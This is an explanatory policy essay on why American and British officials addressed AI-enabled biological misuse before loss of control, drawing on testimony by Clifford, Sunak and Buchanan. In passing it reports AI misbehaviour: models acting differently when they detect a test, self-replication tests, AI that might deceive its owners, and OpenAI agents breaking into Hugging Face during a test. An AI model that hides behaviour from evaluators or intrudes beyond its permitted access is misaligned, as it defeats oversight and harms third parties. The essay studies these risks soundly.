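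Bordelon, who had investigated the funders for months, told Schreckinger that even critics thought most of these people sincerely believed in the dangers. Sincere belief does not rule out self-interest, and Amodei's proposal for compulsory tests would have served both. OpenAI's record is harder to explain as a plan to burden rivals, because it asked Congress in general terms for licences, then resisted detailed rules in Europe and California that would have applied to OpenAI itself.

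## Why did officials act on biological misuse before loss of control?

American officials probably acted on biological misuse first because they already had agencies, experts and a ready-made proposal to address it, and almost nothing comparable for loss of control. Biological misuse also seemed closer at hand, involved a kind of enemy that governments knew, and was something testers could study by questioning a model. But cyberattacks shared most of these features and got less special treatment. British officials also heard similar warnings, yet gave loss of control equal standing with biological misuse.

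The people involved have since said more about why they took AI seriously than about why biology came first, so part of the answer is inference.

### A danger with a date

Rishi Sunak described the origins of the Bletchley summit two and a half years after the event in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Microsoft president Brad Smith's podcast, Tools and Weapons. He recalled that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic came to Downing Street and told him that AI was improving faster than they had expected and would bring new risks he would have to deal with while in office. The next day he told his staff that they needed to do something about it.

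Politicians have more reason to act on a danger that may arrive while they are in power. This favoured biological misuse, which Amodei had placed two to three years away. A PoliticsHome article arguing for the summit cited his Senate testimony and linked it to systems expected in 2024, sooner than Amodei's estimate. Matt Clifford conveyed similar urgency to MPs a week after Bletchley, in evidence recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. Clifford expected companies to invest 10 to 100 times as much in the models they released in 2024, and said nobody could predict what those models would be able to do.

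In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak remembered his three visitors talking about the implications for government, jobs and national security, but he did not say they had singled out biology. Faster progress would also bring loss of control closer, so their warning was a reason to work on both biological misuse and loss of control.

In June 2023 Clifford said that the models expected in two years could enable biological or cyber attacks that killed many people, the Irish Times reported. In the same answer he said the focus should be on learning how to control the models, "because right now we don't". He later complained that headlines about AI killing many people within two years did not reflect his views, according to IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns*. In November he told MPs that he rejected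 the division between long-term and short-term risks. He therefore accepted a timeline similar to Amodei's, but not Amodei's suggestion that governments approach the long-term risks indirectly.

A biological attack might kill millions, but the worst forms of loss of control would be worse. Severity therefore helps explain why officials acted on biological misuse first only if they also considered how soon each danger might arrive and how likely it was.

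### Institutions that already handled weapons

Governments had spent decades trying to keep biological weapons out of the wrong hands, and by 2023 they had several ways to do it:

- The Biological Weapons Convention has banned them since 1975, although it has no inspectors.
- The Australia Group, an informal group of countries that includes the United States and Britain, coordinates export controls on dangerous pathogens and the equipment for growing them.
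- American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government, and the FBI checks the people who handle them.
- Government scientists with security clearance study how such weapons work, in US national laboratories and at Porton Down in England.

No government had a treaty, a licensing system or an established agency for AI systems that resist their developers.

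In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said that employees of AI companies had told the White House they understood some parts of AI safety very well but had little expertise in where AI and biology overlap. They were grateful for help from experts at the departments of Energy and Defense, because the government had "thought about biology for a very long time". The companies had the advantage in frontier AI. Buchanan pointed out that the government had paid for the early development of nuclear weapons, space technology and the internet, but not frontier AI, and that many officials understood it less well as a result.

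Clifford told MPs much the same about companies' ability to test for the most extreme cyber and biological threats.

American officials also had a proposal ready. CSET noted that experts, including a federal advisory board on biosecurity, had been recommending compulsory DNA screening for nearly two decades. The White House wanted an executive order within months and could adopt much of that work. Nobody had a comparable measure against loss of control. In July 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that there was no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. They hoped to find one by 2027, according to CSIS's account of Bletchley.

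A president can fund research into a safeguard that doesn't exist yet, even though he can't require companies to use it. Biden's order commissioned a National Academies study of AI and biology, and he could have commissioned another on loss of control. Governments can also hire the experts they lack. The US AI Safety Institute, which the administration announced during the Bletchley summit, recruited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Emran Mian, a senior British official who testified beside Clifford, said his department had been pleasantly surprised by the people it attracted.

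Existing institutions therefore made biology the easier choice, though officials could have chosen differently. Those institutions could also weaken quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that at times after Trump returned to office, nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

### An enemy that governments recognised

A terrorist who uses a chatbot is a familiar kind of threat, and officials can plan against it without deciding whether a machine can have goals of its own. Clifford gave MPs an example of a catastrophic risk that he said the Bletchley Declaration covered, which was AI helping a terrorist to build a bioweapon. The example was his own, as the Declaration mentions neither terrorists nor weapons.

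Buchanan described a similar way of thinking about Biden's October 2022 limits on chip exports to China. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he said the limits made sense without any assumptions about artificial general intelligence. Officials had justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons and codebreaking. When Gregory Allen interviewed him at CSIS, Allen suggested that a legal document need not state all of its authors' reasons. Buchanan replied that the facts about China's military were "kind of all you need" and declined to speak for his former colleagues.

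Buchanan was talking about chips, but officials may plausibly have written the biological measures in the same spirit. If so, the executive order shows which danger was easier to justify acting on, not necessarily which one worried them more. Buchanan commented on biology in a CBS News interview quoted by AlterNet, when he was already advising Anthropic. He said the administration had been "very alert" to what AI could do in the field.

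Sunak gave a political reason for concentrating on security. He said on the podcast that national security can often keep the support of both main parties, whereas social questions tend to divide them. This helps explain why officials put weapons ahead of biased algorithms, but it is less helpful for loss of control, because few people in 2023 saw that as a party issue.

The idea of machines turning on people was also familiar. GZERO Media's *OK doomer* reported that Biden became much more concerned about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a murderous AI. During the Bletchley summit, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told Times Radio that a "Terminator-style" outcome was possible, though several stages away. Newswav's headline, *Terminator-style loss of control is biggest AI risk* (2023), presented this as her greatest concern. Films had made loss of control easy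 to imagine, but they didn't show officials what to order an agency to do about it.

### A question that testers could ask

Clifford told MPs that Britain's security testing concentrated on misuse. For example, he said, testers wanted to know whether someone could use a model to carry out a large cyberattack, and whether a model could help plan a biological attack from beginning to end. He said both questions were open, and he thought the risk from the models of the day was relatively low.

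Researchers can test for biological misuse risk with uplift studies, which Britain's AI Safety Institute compared to randomised trials in a review of its first year. Loss of control is harder to test for, partly because a system may behave differently when it detects a test. Tests for loss of control were still immature in 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment under its own heading among the subjects that need more research.

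The early uplift studies came out only in January 2024, after Biden had signed his order, whereas a test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself was already public when he signed it. Mian told MPs that the Taskforce had also presented early work at Bletchley on whether AI agents could act independently of the people controlling them, though much of what it presented had not been peer reviewed.

Officials could therefore define the question about biological misuse more clearly than the one about loss of control, but they could not answer it more clearly. The ease of testing for biological misuse probably affected the new institutes' work more than it affected which risk officials put first in 2023.

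### The memory of COVID-19

COVID-19 had killed millions of people by 2023, and the experience probably affected officials who had worked through it. Smith made the connection on his podcast. He said that security experts had often started with bioweapons, "not inappropriately", and asked how someone might create the virus behind the next pandemic. He added that one pandemic a century was more than enough. But Smith is a company executive, and he was looking back from 2026.

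The officials mostly mentioned the pandemic in other contexts. The British government compared its AI taskforce with the Vaccine Taskforce, according to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?*, but that comparison was about delivering results quickly. Sunak was finance minister for most of the pandemic, yet he didn't mention it when he explained to Smith why he had called the summit. He brought up COVID-19 only when talking about supply chains and China. Buchanan remembered the pandemic as one of the crises that occupied Washington in 2021, when few people there cared about AI.

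Official guidance on DNA screening also predated the pandemic by ten years. COVID-19 may have made officials more receptive to warnings about pathogens, but this explanation has the least direct evidence of the five.

### Why cyberattacks got less special treatment

If officials had ranked dangers only by how soon they might happen, whether agencies already existed to handle them, how familiar the enemy was and whether the risk could be tested, cyberattacks should have come before biological misuse.

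| | Biological misuse | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected timing in 2023 | Two to three years, according to Amodei | Already a daily problem | No agreed date |
| Existing institutions | Pathogen rules, export controls, a treaty | Cyber agencies, intelligence services, criminal law | None specifically for it |
| Who would cause the harm | A terrorist or hostile government | A criminal or hostile government | An AI system, perhaps without anyone intending it |
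| Public tests by November 2023 | Expert questioning and small exercises | Early tests of finding and exploiting software flaws | Early tests of self-replication |
| Real cases before 2023 | Rare | Very common | Laboratory examples of unintended goals |

Biden's order gave cyberattacks their own section, largely about protecting infrastructure and government networks, and called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. But only biology had a lower computing threshold, a National Academies study and rules for suppliers outside the AI industry.

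One likely reason is that a model that finds software flaws can also help defenders, a point made in the voluntary commitments. In 2023 Buchanan was pressing for the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI systems that find and repair such flaws. The Defense Department's research agency ran it in 2024 and 2025. He hoped developers would eventually use such tools to check all their code before releasing it. So the White House wanted to encourage much of the ability it was worried about. Biological research has great benefits too, but helping an untrained person obtain a dangerous virus has no defensive use.

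Cyberattacks also offered no obvious equivalent of DNA screening, because a hacker needs little more than a computer and a connection.

Familiarity could even be a reason to do less. Mian told MPs that a cyberattack generated by an AI model would be "very familiar", and he used the example to defend the government's decision not to bring in an AI bill. Officials also understood biological misuse, but DNA screening was still voluntary, which left them an obvious gap to fill. A single biological attack could also do much more harm than a cyberattack, because releasing a contagious pathogen could start a pandemic.

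People who wanted to act early could draw a lesson from cyber policy. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* recalled that engineers had designed the internet without security in mind, and that no meeting like Bletchley took place before it spread. People still faced daily attacks as a result.

By 2026, cyberattacks looked more pressing than biological misuse. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Smith said that cyberattacks had turned out to be "the real issue", since far more people attempt them than try to make viruses or nuclear weapons. Sunak agreed that earlier attention had gone to biological and nuclear risks, while cyberattacks were already happening. Neither man is neutral, since Microsoft sells cybersecurity products and Sunak advises both Microsoft and Anthropic. Even so, Sunak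 hosted the Bletchley summit, and he was unusually direct in admitting that the misuse officials talked about most was not the first to become pressing.

### Why Britain's priorities looked different

British officials had similar institutions to draw on. The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, lists the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence laboratory that runs Porton Down among its partners. Yet the government listed misuse and loss of control as equal subjects in its papers for the summit. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, written for the government, Clifford also called these the two biggest potential risks and gave cyberattacks as his example of misuse. The nature of the biological danger therefore did not force governments to put it ahead of loss of control.

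The UK was also planning a summit, while the US was drafting an executive order. A summit agenda can include a problem that nobody knows how to solve, because the participants only have to discuss it. In an executive order, the president has to tell a particular agency what to produce and by when. Such an instruction is much easier to write about DNA suppliers than about an AI system that might one day deceive its owners. This may explain why existing institutions mattered more in Washington than in London.

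When British officials moved from discussion to testing, their priorities came closer to American ones. Sunak said the institutes would look for security risks in "cyber, bio, nuclear" and related areas, which matches Clifford's account of testing that centred on misuse. But Britain also told its new institute to test for loss of control, which shows that a government could assign this work if it was willing to create a body for it.

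### Did the focus on biology help with loss of control?

Some of what governments built to deal with misuse is also useful against loss of control. A testing institute needs skilled staff, secure computers and the trust of AI companies, whatever it tests for. Clifford described long negotiations over access to models, including an arrangement that barred companies from recording the testers' questions and using them in later models. Officials don't have to repeat all of this work when they add a new kind of test.

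The idea also spread to other countries. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists ten founding members of an international institute network launched in 2024 and reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes. In the United States, Buchanan said in December 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to let the government examine their systems before release, and that OpenAI had released one of the examined systems only days earlier. The reporting rules in Biden's order might have helped too, since they covered tests for self-replication.

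GZERO Media quoted Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, as saying that people who worry about loss of control need to support those who warn about immediate harms, because they need those allies. His argument could also apply to biosecurity experts, who had good contacts in government and a clear request to make.

This case is weaker than it first appears. Britain planned to test for loss of control from the beginning, so its institute doesn't show that a government has to start with biology. The American reporting rules ended before regular reporting began.

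The opposing argument is that focusing on biology led officials to treat AI safety as only a matter of keeping AI from helping dangerous people do harm. On that view, refusals and access limits can appear to be enough, but neither shows what a model will do when nobody is asking it for anything harmful.

Clifford's testimony shows how this affects testing. He said Britain had not asked companies for their models' weights because testers needed to access the models only in the form the public would. That rule is sensible for misuse, since it shows what an attacker could get, but it is much less suitable for loss of control because a company may lose control of a model before releasing it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, and checks on a finished product would have come too late to stop them.

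The British institute's change of name from "safety" to "security" may be a sign of the same narrowing. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports an explanation from inside the institute, that AI safety had grown from a technical issue into a national security issue. However, the AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes continuing research on both misuse and loss of control, and warns that in both areas safeguards are falling further behind what models can do.

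How much the focus on biology helped therefore depends on which safeguards it produced. Close monitoring and strict limits on what a model can access are more useful than refusals, because they can guard against both a model that acts against its developer's wishes and a person who tries to misuse it. But a company that watches only for suspicious customers could miss a model breaking into another company's computers.
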